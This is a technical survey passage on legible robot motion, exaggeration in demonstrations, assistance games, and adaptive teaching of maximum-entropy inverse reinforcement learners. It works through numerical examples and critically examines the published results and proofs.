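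Tests with observers supported the distinction between legibility and predictability. Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to watch videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot and a human arm, each reaching for one of two objects. Viewers of the legible paths identified the goal sooner and more accurately, though the effect was small, with an average score of 6.75 compared with 5.73 for the predictable paths. The predictable paths matched people's expectations better for the dot and the human arm, but not for the two-armed robot. A robot can't reliably depart from what people expect unless it can predict what they expect, and when the researchers asked five more people how they expected this robot to reach, each described a different path. One thought it would come in from the side to avoid knocking over the other object.

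### Exaggeration without a limit

Dragan and Srinivasa also found that the optimization may never stop. With two goals, the score can keep rising as the path bends farther and farther out. A short calculation shows why. Take V_G(q) to be half the squared distance from q to G, and let the observer start at even odds between the right goal G* and the wrong goal G′. The observer's log odds for G* are then

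(G* − G′)·(Q − S).

The log odds are linear in the robot's position. Suppose the robot starts at (0, 0) and the goals are at (1, 4) and (−1, 4), with the right-hand one correct. The log odds are twice the robot's horizontal position. Halfway along a straight path to the correct goal, that position is 0.5 and the observer is 73% confident. If the robot swings out to 2, confidence rises to 98%, and at 5 it is 99.995%. Going farther right always increases the observer's confidence. If the goals were half as far apart, the robot would have to swing out twice as far for the same confidence.

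Real observers don't reason this way about a robot that is heading off into the distance. They may decide that it has broken down or is going somewhere else. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore restrict the optimization to paths whose cost C stays below a cap, and call the permitted paths a trust region, meaning the region where they trust the model of the observer. (They write β for the cap, which has nothing to do with the rationality parameter.)

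To find out where the cap should be, the researchers showed people slow videos of a dot moving toward one of two goals. Each person saw one path and stopped the video when confident of the goal. The 297 usable answers covered a straight path and six caps from 10 to 320. The score for fast, correct answers was significantly higher at every cap from 20 up than for the straight path, and was highest at 40. The researchers had expected the score to fall at caps above 40, but it didn't fall significantly.

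With the largest caps, people tended to answer either at once or at the very end, which suggested that the middle of the path confused them. In a follow-up, 90 people watched the first half of a path and then guessed where the dot was heading. They were more confident with a cap of 40 than with a cap of 320. (The printed p-value of 0.45 must be a misprint, since the reported t-statistic implies about 0.02.) With a cap of 320, they were also much more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither goal. The follow-up is good evidence that observers stop trusting extreme exaggeration, but the best cap of 40 comes from one dot in one scene.

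The model leaves out the possibility that the demonstrator has neither goal, and adding it changes what the learner concludes. Suppose the learner who watches the choice among A, B and C gives a 10% prior probability to the demonstrator choosing at random, and splits the rest evenly between the two rewards. Now make B a more extreme exaggeration by lowering its worth by 3 under both rewards, to 6 and 1, which keeps the difference at 5. A learner who considers only the two rewards would be over 99% confident in the truth after B. The learner who allows for random choice gives the truth just 20% after B, compared with 74% after A, because B is more likely under random choice than under either reward. For this learner, the reward given up by choosing B no longer cancels out, so too much exaggeration lowers confidence in the truth.

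Physical limits also restrict exaggeration. A robot arm can reach only so far, and a teacher in a small field has few routes to choose from. But a legible path can go closer to an obstacle than the expected path does, even when the cost that the observer expects includes a penalty for passing close to it. Dragan and Srinivasa found this in a case where the obstacle's side pointed away from the wrong goal.

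### Rivals on the other side

Exaggeration can also fail when moving away from one rival goal means moving toward another. Dragan and Srinivasa give the example of three goals in a row, with the robot heading for the middle one. If it swings to either side, the observer will suspect the goal on that side, so the most legible path is straight.

With goals at (−1, 4), (0, 4) and (1, 4), the linear model gives the middle goal a probability of one third anywhere on the straight path. If the robot moves 1 unit to either side, the probability falls to 24%. The straight path is therefore the clearest path to the middle goal available, but in this model the observer learns nothing from it until the robot arrives.

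Whether the robot should bend its path depends on the observer's expected goal, E[G | Q]. The slope of log P(G* | Q) with respect to the robot's position is G* − E[G | Q], which has the same form as the condition for the best totals in a lesson. When there are only two goals, the expected goal lies between them, so the robot can always gain by moving farther to the true goal's side. When there are other goals on both sides of the true one, the expected goal can equal the true goal, and the robot then has no reason to go farther in either direction. The same holds for a maximum-entropy learner's reward weights, as long as the teacher can vary the feature counts freely.

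A second rival reward can remove the reason to exaggerate in the three-option example too. Suppose the learner also considers a reward that makes A, B and C worth 8, 10 and 0, and gives each of the three rewards a prior probability of one third. B is the best option under this new rival, so the learner gives the true reward a probability of only 23% after seeing B, compared with 65% after seeing A. If the teacher can show just one choice, it should be A, the best option. In a long lesson, the best mixture still contains about 12% B, less than the 27% that someone simply doing the task would produce.

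Exaggeration is also pointless when the best performance is already clear. Goyal and colleagues give the example of a robot heading for one end of a corridor or the other. Moving efficiently toward one end takes the robot away from the other, so the most predictable path is also the most legible.

A path that makes a robot's destination clear may not tell people what they need to know. In a study with 45 people, Goyal and colleagues had a robot repeatedly meet each person head-on in a corridor 2 metres wide. People changed speed more abruptly when the robot's motion made its destination clear than when it signalled which side it would pass on. They also rated the destination version's competence at 4.6 out of 9, compared with about 5.7 for two versions that signalled a side and adapted it to the person's movements. A version that signalled a fixed side led to smoother walking than the destination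 version but did not get significantly better ratings, so adapting probably accounted for much of the improvement in ratings. Still, the smoother walking suggests that people needed to know whether the robot would pass on the left or the right, which a path down the middle doesn't show.

Recent planners try to exaggerate only where it is useful. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) lets the designer adjust the amount of exaggeration. In *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026), Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues have the robot decide whether to exaggerate from the layout of the scene. They call a scene ambiguous if an observer watching the efficient path would not favour the true goal over some other goal by a set margin. In practice, the robot exaggerates if another goal lies inside an ellipse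 drawn around its route, and otherwise takes the efficient path.

They tested this in simulation against a planner that always exaggerates. The score rewarded distance from the wrong goal in ambiguous scenes and short paths in clear ones. On a navigation task, the selective planner scored 0.76 in clear scenes, while the exaggerating planner scored 0.32. In ambiguous scenes, the selective planner scored slightly lower, 0.59 compared with 0.62, but its paths were much shorter. No people watched these paths, so the scores measure the geometry of the motion rather than what an observer would infer from it.

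Where the observers stand can matter as much as where the goals are. Yammanuru and colleagues plan a robot's path for several observers who each see only part of the scene, so an exaggerated curve doesn't help an observer who can't see it. Some of the observers are adversaries, and the robot is meant to hide its goal from them. It can do this by exaggerating its motion toward a decoy, which uses the same calculation as legible motion but with a false goal in place of the true one.

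## How much performance a teacher should give up to inform

The teacher gave up one unit of reward by showing B instead of A, and whether that was worthwhile depends on the choices the learner faces later. If the learner faces the same three options, the teacher gains nothing, because even before any demonstration the learner's mean values for A, B and C are 9.5, 6.5 and 5, so it correctly picks A. Suppose instead that the learner must choose between B and a new option that it knows is worth 8. After seeing A, it values B at 7.7 and wrongly chooses the new option, which loses 1. After seeing B, it values B at almost 9 and chooses B. Showing B therefore avoids a loss of 1 each time such a choice comes up, which more than makes up for the reward the teacher gave up from the second choice on.

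In the apprenticeship form of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the human and the robot take turns in a learning phase, and then the robot works alone in a deployment phase. Both players try to maximize the human's total reward over the two phases. The human therefore has a reason to teach only when the robot's later work gains more reward than the demonstration loses.

### Giving up 0.02 to gain 4.1

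In the paperclip example, the human goes first and can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot starts with a uniform prior over θ from 0 to 1.

This robot assumes a perfect expert, who would make two staples if θ is below 0.5, two paperclips if it is above 0.5, and one of each only if it is exactly 0.5. When the robot sees two staples, its mean estimate of θ is 0.25, and it makes 90 staples. When it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

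Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a human who makes one of each gives up 0.02. The robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9, which is a gain of 4.1.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the total value of what the human and robot make. If the human makes two staples, they make 92 staples in total, worth 92(1 − θ). If the human makes one of each, they make 51 of each, worth 51. The human should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 and 0.554. The robot's responses are still best when the human follows this rule, so the two strategies form an equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

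A robot that knew θ would start making 50 of each at a slightly lower value, 4/9, or about 0.444. Between 0.444 and 0.446, the human would like the robot to make both items, but making one of each to show this would lose more than it gains. At θ = 0.445, for instance, the human would lose 0.11 on their own items and gain only 0.05 on the robot's. This gap shrinks as the robot produces more. If the robot could make only 1.8 of one item or 1 of each, the human should make one of each only when θ is between about 0.474 and 0.526.

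Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example to prove that in some apprenticeship games, expert demonstration isn't the human's best response to a robot that expects it. The theorem establishes only that such games exist. In this one, the human's better strategy raises the expected total over all values of θ only from 69 to 69.27, because just 11% or so of the values fall inside the interval.

The result also holds if the robot expects a Boltzmann-rational human, as long as β is above about 0.34. Making one of each still leads the robot to a mean estimate of 0.5, by symmetry, and the interval is unchanged. With a lower β, two staples move the robot's estimate so little that it makes 50 of each whatever the human demonstrates. A human who cares only about staples then gets 50 of them instead of 90, and no single demonstration can prevent this.

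### One trajectory in place of many

In larger problems, the human can't check every pair of strategies. For rewards that are linear in the features, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose an approximate rule. The human picks the trajectory ξ that maximizes

θ*·μ(ξ) − η‖μ_θ* − μ(ξ)‖².

The first term is the reward that the demonstration earns. In the second, μ_θ* is the vector of average feature counts that the learner would expect from a demonstrator with the true weights. The number η sets how much reward the human will give up to bring the demonstration's feature counts closer to μ_θ*. The second term uses squared distance because the learner's regret, which would be ideal, takes a lot of computation.

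A maximum-entropy learner looks for a reward function under which the average feature counts over many noisy trajectories match those of the demonstration. The human shows only one trajectory, so to teach the right reward, that trajectory's feature counts have to match the average. The best-performing trajectory's counts usually don't, because it leaves out the second-best options that a noisy demonstrator sometimes chooses.

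Suppose a visitor has ten minutes and can spend each one at a pond worth 2, on a lawn worth 1 or in a car park worth 0. With β = 1, the learner expects this visitor to spend 6.65 minutes at the pond, 2.45 on the lawn and 0.90 in the car park. The rule then gives these demonstrations:

| η | Minutes at the pond, on the lawn, in the car park | Reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10, 0, 0 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 8, 2, 0 | 18 |
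| 1 | 7, 3, 0 | 17 |
| 2 | 7, 2, 1 | 16 |

After seeing the best performance, a learner without a prior concludes that the pond is infinitely better than everything else, and it can't tell whether the lawn is better than the car park. After seeing the last demonstration, it puts the pond 1.25 above the lawn and the lawn 0.69 above the car park. The true differences are both 1, so its estimates are rough but in the right order.

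Under this rule, the demonstrator doesn't exaggerate but shows the most typical behaviour that fits into one trajectory. B, by contrast, was informative because it was odd under the rival reward. The rule also has no term for the learner's prior, so the demonstrator doesn't overshoot.

### The experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the rule in simulation on a grid with three or ten features, each strongest at one point and fading with distance. The demonstrator started in the middle and moved for half the available time. A maximum-entropy learner then estimated the weights and took over. The researchers randomly drew 500 sets of true weights between −1 and 1 and, for each set, compared the rule with an expert who simply maximized reward. They chose η beforehand by cross-validation.

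| Measure (lower is better) | Expert, 3 features | Rule, 3 features | Expert, 10 features | Rule, 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 11.3 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| Divergence between trajectory distributions | 5.53 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Squared distance between rewards | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

The demonstrator following the rule did significantly better than the expert on every measure. On one map with two areas of high reward, the expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the learner found out where the reward was highest and little else. The demonstrator following the rule visited both areas. With ten features, the learner's weights after the rule-based demonstration were almost as far from the truth as after the expert's, but its regret was 73% lower.

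None of these measures includes the reward that the demonstrator gave up, so we can't tell from the results whether the teaching was worth that loss. The comparison also somewhat favours the rule, because this learner assumes a noisy demonstrator and the expert was perfect. A demonstrator with the kind of noise the learner assumed might have closed part of the gap without trying to teach.

### Why an intermediate β did best

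The researchers also varied the β that the learner assumed and found that regret was lowest at an intermediate value. They reason that a learner with a very low β learns nothing from what it sees, while one with a very high β expects many different rewards to produce the same trajectory, so the teacher cannot distinguish those rewards for the learner.

The first half of this claim is hard to dispute, but the second half can't hold for every teacher. In the three-option example, showing B makes the learner 64% confident in the truth at β = 0.1, 99% at β = 1 and almost certain at β = 5. A higher β only helps there, so the optimum must come from some restriction on the teacher.

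One likely limitation in the experiment is the rule itself, which aims for the average counts of the noisy demonstrator the learner assumes. In the pond and lawn example, suppose the teacher ignores reward and matches those counts as closely as possible. At β = 5, the closest demonstration is ten minutes at the pond, the same as the expert's. At β = 0.1, the learner expects nearly equal times everywhere, so the closest demonstration is 4 minutes at the pond and 3 each at the lawn and the car park, which makes the lawn and the car park look equally good. The learner ranks all three places correctly only at β = 1.

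But the teacher could show 7, 2 and 1 minutes to all three learners. Without a prior, they would then infer the same weights up to scale, and so the same best policy. A teacher who was free to keep this demonstration would therefore get the same regret at every β. This may not fully hold in the experiment, where the prior limited each weight to between −1 and 1. A learner with a low β would need large weights to explain strong preferences, and these could fall outside that range.

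For a Bayesian learner, the reward that a demonstration loses under each hypothesis determines whether a high β helps. Let r(ξ,θ) be the reward that ξ loses compared with the best trajectory for θ. For a maximum-entropy learner, or one who sees a single choice, the log-likelihood ratio in favour of θ* over θ′ approaches

β (r(ξ,θ′) − r(ξ,θ*)) + log(m/k)

as β grows, where m and k are the numbers of equally good best trajectories under θ′ and θ*. B loses 6 under the rival and 1 under the truth, so its evidence grows by 5 for each unit of β. Whenever the teacher has a demonstration that is a smaller mistake under the truth than under the rival, a higher β makes it more convincing, without limit.

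Sometimes no such demonstration exists. Suppose the learner across the muddy field considers only −1 and −2 as possible rewards for mud, at even odds. To teach −1, the teacher walks through the mud, which loses 1 under the truth and 2 under the rival. To teach −2, the teacher can only stay dry, which is the best choice under both:

| β | Belief in −1 after a muddy walk | Belief in −2 after a dry walk |
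|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51% | 51% |
| 1 | 69% | 55% |
| 5 | 99% | 50% |

The second column peaks at β = 0.88, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' explanation predicts. Their explanation therefore fits a teacher who wants to convey that something is very bad to a learner who already suspects it is bad, but not a teacher who wants to convey that it is only mildly bad and is willing to get muddy.

Another obstacle for a teacher who shows only optimal actions is that the same action can be optimal for more than one goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) studies a person and a robot stacking blocks. Two blocks are already in place, and the person adds the third before the robot adds the fourth. One target shape needs both new blocks beside the stack, and the other needs one beside it and one on top. If the person wants the first shape, placing a block beside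 the stack is the only good move. If they want the second, beside and on top are equally good, so a perfectly rational person would place the block beside the stack half the time.

If b is the robot's prior probability for the first shape, its belief in that shape after seeing a block beside the stack approaches 2b/(1 + b) as β goes to infinity. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling. With a prior of 20%, the ceiling is 33%, so the robot puts its block on top and builds the wrong shape. The robot makes the same mistake with any prior below one third, and the person can't prevent it. In this example the robot's belief rises steadily with β toward the ceiling, so no intermediate value of β is best.

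This limit comes partly from an assumption that excludes moves such as placing a block far from the others. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave these moves out because they are exponentially less likely under either goal and would normally make the robot stop relying on its model. That is reasonable for a robot that has to act safely, but it also excludes mistakes that could be informative if they were smaller under one goal than under the other.

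### Demonstrators who inform by mistake

People who aren't teaching can also reveal more by performing worse. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated demonstrators with various biases and gave the learner the correct model of each bias. They measured the mutual information between the behaviour and the reward, which is how much seeing the behaviour reduces the learner's uncertainty about the reward.

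In some problems with one state and two actions, a perfectly rational demonstrator's policy reveals nothing about the reward, while a Boltzmann demonstrator's policy reveals everything. This can happen when the same action is always better, but by an amount that depends on the reward, because only the frequency of the noisy demonstrator's mistakes reveals that amount. The proof assumes that the learner knows the exact probability of each action, which would take a great many observations.

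Their simulations showed the learner at most 30 steps at a time, using 20 random problems with ten states, two actions and 64 possible rewards. With 30 steps, a Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 10 taught the learner more than a perfectly rational one did. So did six of the other seven kinds of biased demonstrator, each at its most informative setting. An optimistic demonstrator, who overestimates the chance of good outcomes, was the most informative.

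In a driving simulation, the bias was short-sightedness. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars under all four possible rewards, so the learner's average log loss was 1.383, close to the 1.386 (log 4) it would get by guessing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake the car in front when the preference for speed was strong enough, and merged otherwise, which reduced the loss to 0.690.

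Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate to robots. Going off the road is acceptable in a simulator, but elsewhere the harm from such mistakes could far outweigh what the learner gains. A deliberate teacher can also usually inform the learner while giving up less performance. The short-sighted driver makes the same kinds of mistakes whether or not they are informative, while a teacher can choose the one mistake that distinguishes the true reward from the alternatives and perform well the rest of the time. The gains from short-sighted demonstrations also depend on the learner having a roughly correct model of the bias.

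### When informing costs little or nothing

In the block game, the person can signal either shape without giving up any reward. Placing a block beside the stack is a best first move for one shape, and placing it on top is a best first move for the other. If the robot knows that the person is choosing moves to inform it, it can treat each move as a signal for one shape, and the pair always builds the right one. The person was unable to convey the first shape only because the robot was literal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe a class of such games, in which every goal has its own signal and each signal still allows the best possible result.

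The learner can also help make demonstrations informative. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022), the learner shapes the environment in which an expert acts, for instance by choosing which doors in a maze to unlock. The expert then just does the task, perfectly or with Boltzmann noise. If two rewards lead to the same route in one maze, the learner can try another in which the routes differ, so the expert doesn't have to perform badly to be informative. But a maze that reveals a lot about the reward may not be the one in which the expert earns the most, so some performance may still be lost through the choice of maze instead of through the demonstration.

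When a person's choices are noisy, an assistant can even help by withholding information. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) describes an assistant that can leave a person with either a full manual page or a short summary. Both contain enough information for the right choice, but a Boltzmann-rational person is more likely to misread the full page, so the paper concludes that the assistant should sometimes withhold it.

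Finding the best balance between informing and performing is hard in general. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a human and an assistant who play many rounds, each with a preference that only the human sees. If the paperclip game had 100 possible values of θ, there would be 3¹⁰⁰ × 3³ pairs of strategies, or about 10⁴⁹. Diminishing returns make the problem manageable. Once the assistant has a fixed response to each human action, the human can pick the action that leads to the best total, and adding a response to the assistant's set helps less when the set already contains more responses.

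Using this structure, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient algorithms whose average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of what the best pair of strategies would earn. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomized algorithms exist for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. This limit applies to the worst case; in the original paperclip game, comparing three totals gives the exact answer.

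Methods without such guarantees can handle much larger problems. Earlier work on assistance games mostly used about ten possible rewards or fewer, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible rewards.

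## Teaching a maximum-entropy learner one demonstration at a time

A teacher who watches a learner's progress can adapt to it, which a teacher who plans the whole lesson in advance can't do. For example, a driving instructor who notices that a pupil copes with traffic but can't park can spend the next hour on parking. Kamalaruban and colleagues studied this kind of teaching for a maximum-entropy learner that takes one demonstration at a time. In each round, the teacher looks at the learner's current policy and shows a demonstration, and the learner updates its weights.

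### A learner with a single guess

At round t the learner has reward weights θ_t and acts on the causal-entropy policy for them, with β = 1. Let μ^π be the feature counts it expects from that policy, starting where the demonstration starts. After seeing the demonstration ξ, it moves to

θ_t+1 = θ_t + η (μ(ξ) − μ^π),

where η is the step size. If the demonstration contains more of a feature than the learner expected, the weight of that feature goes up. This is one step of gradient ascent on the log-likelihood of the demonstration. If the step takes the weights outside a ball of fixed radius, the learner uses the nearest point in the ball instead.

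This learner holds a point estimate, not a posterior, and its only prior is its initial estimate. It also does not track how many demonstrations it has seen. With a constant step size, a learner that reached a certain weight after five demonstrations reacts to the next one exactly as it would if it had reached that weight after 500.

The order of the demonstrations matters too. Suppose a learner with η = 0.5 starts at a garden weight of 0 and sees the walker choose the garden path once and the plain path once. Its weight ends at −0.03 if the garden walk comes first and at +0.03 if it comes last. For a Bayesian maximum-entropy learner with a prior centred on zero, the most probable weight would be 0 in either order.

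### The omniscient teacher

The omniscient teacher knows θ_t, η, the update rule and the target θ*. It picks the demonstration that leaves the learner closest to the target. Before any correction for leaving the ball, the squared distance after the update is

‖θ_t+1 − θ*‖² = ‖θ_t − θ*‖² − 2η (θ* − θ_t)·(μ(ξ) − μ^π) + η² ‖μ(ξ) − μ^π‖².

The second term gets larger as the demonstration pushes the learner more strongly toward the target. The third is a penalty for steps that go too far or off to the side. If the teacher could choose any feature counts at all, it would set θ_t+1 equal to θ*, which requires

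μ(ξ) = μ^π − (θ_t − θ*)/η.

A smaller step size makes these ideal counts more extreme, and often no trajectory has them, as with the impossible walk through 2.5 gardens. In that example, the target weight is 1, and the best a teacher can do is show five garden walks, which move the learner's weight to 0.25, 0.47, 0.66, 0.83 and 0.98. The teacher should then stop, because a sixth walk would move it to 1.12 or 0.62, depending on the path. Five walks by someone who has a garden weight of 1 but isn't trying to teach would move the learner to only about 0.45 on average.

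Kamalaruban and colleagues also require each demonstration to be an actual run of the teacher's policy. The teacher can choose only the starting state, unless the policy or the environment involves chance, in which case it can also choose the most useful of the possible runs. It can't deliberately take a worse action to teach the learner something, as the teacher who showed option B instead of A did.

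The restriction can leave a teacher with very little choice. An optimal walker who likes gardens always takes the garden path, so the teacher cannot show a plain walk, even if the learner's garden weight is already too high. After 100 garden walks, that weight would be about 3.9.

### A target that differs from the true reward

But that may be what the teacher wants, because the target weights in this work needn't equal the true ones. The aim is for the learner to earn nearly as much reward as an optimal policy, but the learner acts noisily, so with the true weight of 1 it would take the garden path only 73% of the time. It needs a weight of 4.6 to take that path 99% of the time. A teacher should therefore aim for weights larger than the true ones if the goal is performance rather than conveying the reward itself.

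Kamalaruban and colleagues call a learner learnable if some weights in its ball of allowed weights make its noisy policy perform nearly as well as the teacher's. For linear rewards, they state in their appendix that some weights match the teacher's expected reward exactly. This is impossible for an optimal teacher if mistakes reduce reward, because a noisy policy sometimes makes them. The learner can, however, get arbitrarily close. Its soft policy maximizes reward plus entropy, and with k actions the discounted entropy is at most log k/(1 − γ). A learner whose weights are c times the true ones therefore loses at most log k/(c(1 − γ)) in true reward. A close match requires large weights, and so a large ball.

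### How demanding the guarantee is

The main theorem is that the omniscient teacher needs only O(log 1/ε) demonstrations to bring the learner's expected reward within ε of its own. To see where the logarithm comes from, write the demonstration's feature counts as

μ(ξ) = μ^π + (ρ/η)(θ* − θ_t) + δ,

where ρ is the share of the remaining distance that the demonstration closes and δ is its deviation from the ideal direction. Substituting this into the update gives

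θ_t+1 − θ* = (1 − ρ)(θ_t − θ*) + ηδ.

If ρ never falls below some fixed level and δ is negligible, each demonstration shrinks the distance by at least a constant factor. Cutting the distance to a tenth therefore takes only a fixed number of extra demonstrations.

The theorem requires a learnable target that the teacher knows and, in every round, some demonstration with a large enough ρ and a small enough δ. The limit on δ is extremely strict because it is proportional to (1 − γ)¹⁰ε⁴. Suppose γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1, the learner has four features, rewards are at most 1, ρ and η are both 0.5, and the learner starts at distance 1 in a ball of radius 1. The theorem then guarantees success after 31 demonstrations, provided none deviates by more than about 10⁻¹⁹.

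Much of this strictness comes from the proof, which works with squared distances and at one point replaces a small difference between two policies with a constant. Keeping that difference and applying the triangle inequality to the last equation gives a limit proportional to (1 − γ)³ε, or about 3 × 10⁻⁶ in the example. This limit is still hard to satisfy with a few dozen demonstrations to choose from, and hardest near the target, where the teacher needs a single trajectory whose counts almost equal the learner's average. No such walk exists in the garden example, because the average is 0.731 gardens and a walk includes either none or one.

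The theorem also doesn't establish how much more slowly this learner would learn from random demonstrations. For that comparison, Kamalaruban and colleagues cite earlier work on regression and classification, where an omniscient teacher needed exponentially fewer examples than a random one.

### The black-box teacher

Nobody knows a human learner's step size, so the black-box teacher of Kamalaruban and colleagues doesn't use the learner's weights or update rule. Instead, every B rounds, it estimates the learner's behaviour by having the learner do the task k times from each starting state. It then picks the starting state and run with the largest difference in true reward between the teacher's behaviour and the learner's estimated behaviour.

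Yengera and colleagues point out that if the reward is linear, this difference is the product of the true weights and μ(ξ) − μ^π. The omniscient teacher's second term has the same form, but with θ* − θ_t, the correction the learner still needs, in place of the true weights. The black-box rule selects the task on which the learner is losing the most reward, on the assumption that a demonstration of that task will help, and has no guarantee of convergence.

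### Choosing by likelihood ratio

Yengera and colleagues proposed a rule that needs even less information. The teacher picks the demonstration with the highest ratio of its likelihood under the teacher's policy to its likelihood under the learner's:

Π π*(a|s) / π_t(a|s),

where the product runs over the steps of the demonstration, π* is the teacher's policy and π_t is the learner's. The teacher needs to know both policies, but not the true reward or how the learner updates. If the teacher's policy is deterministic, every run it can show has probability 1 under that policy, so the rule picks the run that the learner would be least likely to produce.

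A lemma in their appendix explains why the ratio measures progress. Assume deterministic transitions, no discounting and a teacher's policy that is the soft policy for θ*. For a maximum-entropy learner, the logarithm of the ratio is then (θ* − θ_t)·μ(ξ) plus a term that doesn't depend on the demonstration. Subtracting (θ* − θ_t)·μ^π from both sides and rearranging gives

(θ* − θ_t)·(μ(ξ) − μ^π) = log [P(ξ | θ*) / P(ξ | θ_t)] + K_t,

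where K_t is the same for every demonstration from a given starting state. The left side is the push toward the target from the omniscient teacher's formula. When η is small, the penalty for large steps hardly matters, and the squared distance to the target falls by about 2η times the right side. The demonstration with the highest ratio therefore brings the learner closest.

This is the same log-likelihood ratio that measured evidence for a Bayesian learner, but it compares the target only with the learner's current guess. K_t is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the learner's distribution over trajectories to the target's, so it is never negative. Any demonstration that is more likely under the target than under the learner's guess therefore moves the learner closer to the target, as long as the step is small enough. In the garden example, when the learner's weight is 0 and the target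 is 1, a garden walk has a likelihood ratio of 1.46, whose logarithm is 0.38, and K_t is 0.12. With η = 0.5, the formula gives a drop of 0.50 in the squared distance after one garden walk. The actual drop is 0.44 because the step is not very small.

The teachers in the experiments also choose the starting state. The lemma doesn't strictly cover this case, because the ratio omits K_t, which varies with the starting state.

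Yengera and colleagues state that their rule, too, needs only O(log 1/ε) demonstrations to bring the learner's weights within ε of the target. But the conditions in their proof can hold only if the learner is already that close before the first demonstration. Let L be the largest length that a vector of feature counts can have, D the learner's initial distance from the target, and η the largest step size. The proof requires ηL to be at most 1 and at most ε²ρ²/4, where ρ is again the share of the distance closed in each round. As they define it, ρ can't exceed ηL/D. Together, these three conditions imply that D ≤ ε/2.

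Because the rule always picks the demonstration that pushes the learner hardest, a learner with a fixed step size jumps back and forth across the target once it gets near. A guarantee of this kind might hold for a learner whose steps shrink as it approaches the target, but the published proof doesn't establish it.

Yengera and colleagues also applied the ratio to behavioural cloning, in which a learner copies the teacher's actions without inferring a reward. The lemma holds only approximately for such a learner.

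### The driving experiments

Kamalaruban and colleagues tested their teachers in a simple driving simulator. A car always moves forward along a road and can steer left, go straight or steer right. The main experiment had eight types of road and five roads of each type, with 20 positions on each road. The reward was linear in eight features:

| Feature of the car's position | Weight |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian | −10 |
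| Car | −5 |
| Pedestrian directly ahead | −5 |
| Car directly ahead | −2 |
| Stone | −1 |
| Carpool lane | −1 |
| Grass | −0.5 |
| Police | 0 |

The learner had trained on four types of road, where it learned to avoid cars and stones. It still had to learn to avoid grass, keep its distance from pedestrians and stay out of the carpool lane. The results are averages over 10 runs. The omniscient teacher brought the learner's weights to the target fastest. The black-box teacher was slower, but still much faster than a teacher who picked demonstrations at random. On the roads with a carpool lane, the black-box teacher closed the gap in reward faster than the omniscient one, because it picks the roads where the learner loses the most reward.

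The black-box teacher mostly chose roads from which the learner could learn something new. It tested the learner only every fifth round, so it tended to stay with one type of road for five rounds at a time. Each test consisted of five drives from each of 40 starting positions, so the learner completed 200 test drives for every five demonstrations it received.

In a second experiment, the carpool lane was now worth +1 to the teacher, but −5 if police were present. A weighted sum of features can't express this, because police change the reward only in that lane. A learner with a linear reward made no progress on roads with both a carpool lane and police, whether the teacher was black-box or random. The black-box teacher did worse than the random one overall, because the loss was largest on those roads and it kept demonstrating them. When the researchers added the square of a second weighted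 sum to the learner's reward function, the learner could represent the combination, and the black-box teacher was again much faster than the random one.

Yengera and colleagues used a similar simulator that included the carpool rule, and a learner that could represent that rule. In each round, the teacher chose a starting position and showed all its demonstrations from there. Averaged over 10 runs, the ratio rule did about as well as the black-box teacher, which needs the true reward, and better than the omniscient teacher. One possible reason is that the learner's problem is no longer convex with a non-linear reward, so steering the learner straight toward one fixed set of weights may not be the best way to improve its driving.

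The ratio rule also beat SCOT, the set-cover method, which chose a set of demonstrations before the lesson and continued with random ones after showing them all. SCOT selects demonstrations for a learner who needs to see each constraint only once, but this learner takes a small step each time and needs repetition. The result is good evidence for adapting to a gradient learner, but it shows little about how well SCOT teaches the learners it was designed for.

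Using the ratio of the two likelihoods worked better than using either one alone. A separate experiment trained a neural network to copy actions on grid navigation tasks. It had no teacher and used a hand-made difficulty score in place of the teacher's likelihood. There, the learner's likelihood alone worked about as well as the full ratio, and the full ratio led to faster learning than a random order.

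Yengera and colleagues found that teaching worked about as well when the teacher observed the learner's policy only every 40 rounds as when it observed the policy continuously. In that test, however, each observation gave the teacher the learner's exact policy.

### One test drive per demonstration

Zayanov, Melo and Lopes (2023), in *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback*, cut the testing to a single drive per round. The teacher must now solve its own inverse reinforcement learning problem, inferring the learner's current reward from very little behaviour. The learner also changes after every demonstration, so old test drives reflect rewards it no longer holds.

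The algorithm has three parts. First, the teacher chooses where the learner's test drive should start. It weighs many possible rewards by how well they explain the learner's past drives, counting older drives less, and picks the position where its estimate of the learner's policy could be most wrong, measured by the 95th percentile of the possible loss. Second, after the drive, the teacher updates its estimate of the learner's weights by maximum causal entropy, starting from the previous estimate and using only the newest drive. Third, it chooses a demonstration by the likelihood ratio.

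They compared this algorithm with four alternatives in the driving simulator, averaging over 16 runs. The table gives the number of rounds before the learner's expected reward came within a given distance of the optimum:

| Teacher | Within 2 | Within 1 | Within 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the learner's policy exactly | 5 | 11 | 27 |
| Full algorithm, one test drive per round | 8 | 19 | 46 |
| Same, but with random starting positions for tests | 13 | 25 | 49 |
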